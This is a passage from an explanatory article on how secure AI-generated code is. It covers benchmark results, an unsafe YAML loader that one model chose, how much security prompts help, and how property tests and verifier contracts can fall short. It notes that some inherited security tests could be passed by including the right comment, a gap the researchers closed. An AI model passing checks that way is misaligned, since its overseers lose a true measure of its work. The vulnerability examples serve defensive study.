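The gap ranges from about 65 percentage points to fewer than eight, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of the variation. SusVibes uses only features that a human developer had already implemented insecurely, and LSCBench favours vulnerabilities whose fixes touch many lines in large projects. A score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of everyday generated code is vulnerable. But when a task carries a known security risk, passing the functional tests is weak evidence that the model avoided it. Even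 in the last row, six of the 48 tasks had no secure solution in any of five attempts.

An example from LSCBench shows that ordinary testing, even when thorough, can miss a security flaw. Kimi K3 had to write a Java service that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. It read 11 other files for context, wrote the service, and tested it with 33 checks of its own. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The model had used the YAML library's default loader, which creates an object of any Java class that a file specifies. An attacker can use that to run code on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted loader and passed all the tests.

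Success depended heavily on the type of weakness. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were functional and secure, compared with 2.4% for tasks where the server had to refuse requests to certain addresses and 0.7% for tasks where it had to withhold information. Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer checks array bounds anyway, but has to think about who will use the program to decide what it should reveal. Memory safety accounts for only 24 of the 150 vulnerabilities, and safe Rust would do little about most of the others.

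When models filled in functions, the task most like completing a Rust interface, their code was no more secure than when they rebuilt a whole module, and it was often less secure. The surrounding code may lead a model to reproduce the original vulnerable design. Some models also seem to have memorized the original project's code, including its flaw.

A reminder to write secure code helps some models much more than others. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint score rose by just 1.1 points. More specific guidance can help more. In the BaxBench experiment, automatically supplied security requirements raised the secure share of working programs from 65% to 86%, but mostly because the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21. The number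 that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. A prompt written to match the benchmark's attacks produced 23 such programs, but a developer wouldn't normally know the attacks in advance.

Security tests, like other tests, can miss faults. *DualGauge* (2025) notes that a model's code may block the common form of an attack but not an unusual one. Security tests can also check the wrong thing. Some of the tests that Wu and colleagues inherited searched the source text, so a solution could pass by including the right comment. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program, and required them to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. They also pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and checked that the tests still failed. Anyone translating a C project with past vulnerabilities could build tests from its old fixes in the same way.

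### Properties and proofs

A property is a statement that should hold for every input, so a test of it doesn't need a list of expected answers. For `common`, three properties are enough:

```rust
fn check(a: &[i32], b: &[i32]) {
    let r = common(a, b);
    assert!(r.windows(2).all(|w| w[0] < w[1]));
    assert!(r.iter().all(|x| a.contains(x) && b.contains(x)));
    assert!(a.iter().all(|x| !b.contains(x) || r.contains(x)));
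}
```

The first assertion requires the result to be in ascending order without repeats. The other two require it to contain every value found in both lists and no other values. Only one list satisfies all three assertions, so they completely specify this function.

A program can now call `check` on thousands of random lists, but it should draw their values from a small range. If it draws ten numbers for each list from the full 32-bit range, two lists have about a one in 43 million chance of sharing a value. The right answer would almost always be an empty list, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. Drawing from the numbers 0 to 9 makes shared values common and also produces plenty of repeats within each list.

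For security, the property can be as simple as "the program never accesses memory it shouldn't". A random test of `byte_at` under ASan or Miri would soon try to read a byte past the end. For programs with more complicated inputs, a fuzzer generates inputs, keeps the ones that reach new code, and varies them further. ENCRUST used a fuzzer to generate 1,000 inputs for each of eight C libraries that came without tests.

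A verifier goes further and tries to prove the property for all inputs. The programmer writes a contract with a precondition, which callers must ensure, and a postcondition, which the function must then guarantee. But a proof can succeed because the contract says too little, as with this function for a server that sends a client's message back:

```rust
// precondition:  n <= buffer.len()
// postcondition: result.len() == n
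fn reply(buffer: &[u8], n: usize) -> Vec<u8> {
    buffer[..n].to_vec()
}
```

The server stores each message in the same 1,000-byte buffer, and `n` is the message length that the client reports. Suppose a client sends three bytes but reports 500. The function returns 500 bytes, and up to 497 of them may come from another client's message. The precondition still holds, because 500 is less than 1,000, and the function stays inside the buffer and returns 500 bytes, as the postcondition requires. A verifier can prove all of this, and there is no unsafe code for Miri to flag.

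The postcondition is also too weak, since a body that returns `n` zeros satisfies it. Substituting an obviously wrong body exposes gaps in a contract, just as it does in a test suite. If the proof still succeeds, the contract needs more detail. The author could require the result to equal the first `n` bytes of the buffer.

That stronger postcondition still permits the leak. The specification also needs to require that `n` not exceed the number of bytes the client actually sent, but the function doesn't receive that number. Someone has to notice that the client controls `n`, add that number as a parameter and put the limit in the precondition. The verifier can then reject any caller that passes on the client's `n` without checking it.

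Some security requirements concern something other than a function's result, such as its response time. A contract for Django's password check might require it to return true exactly when the password is correct. The version that revealed usernames through its response time could still satisfy that contract.
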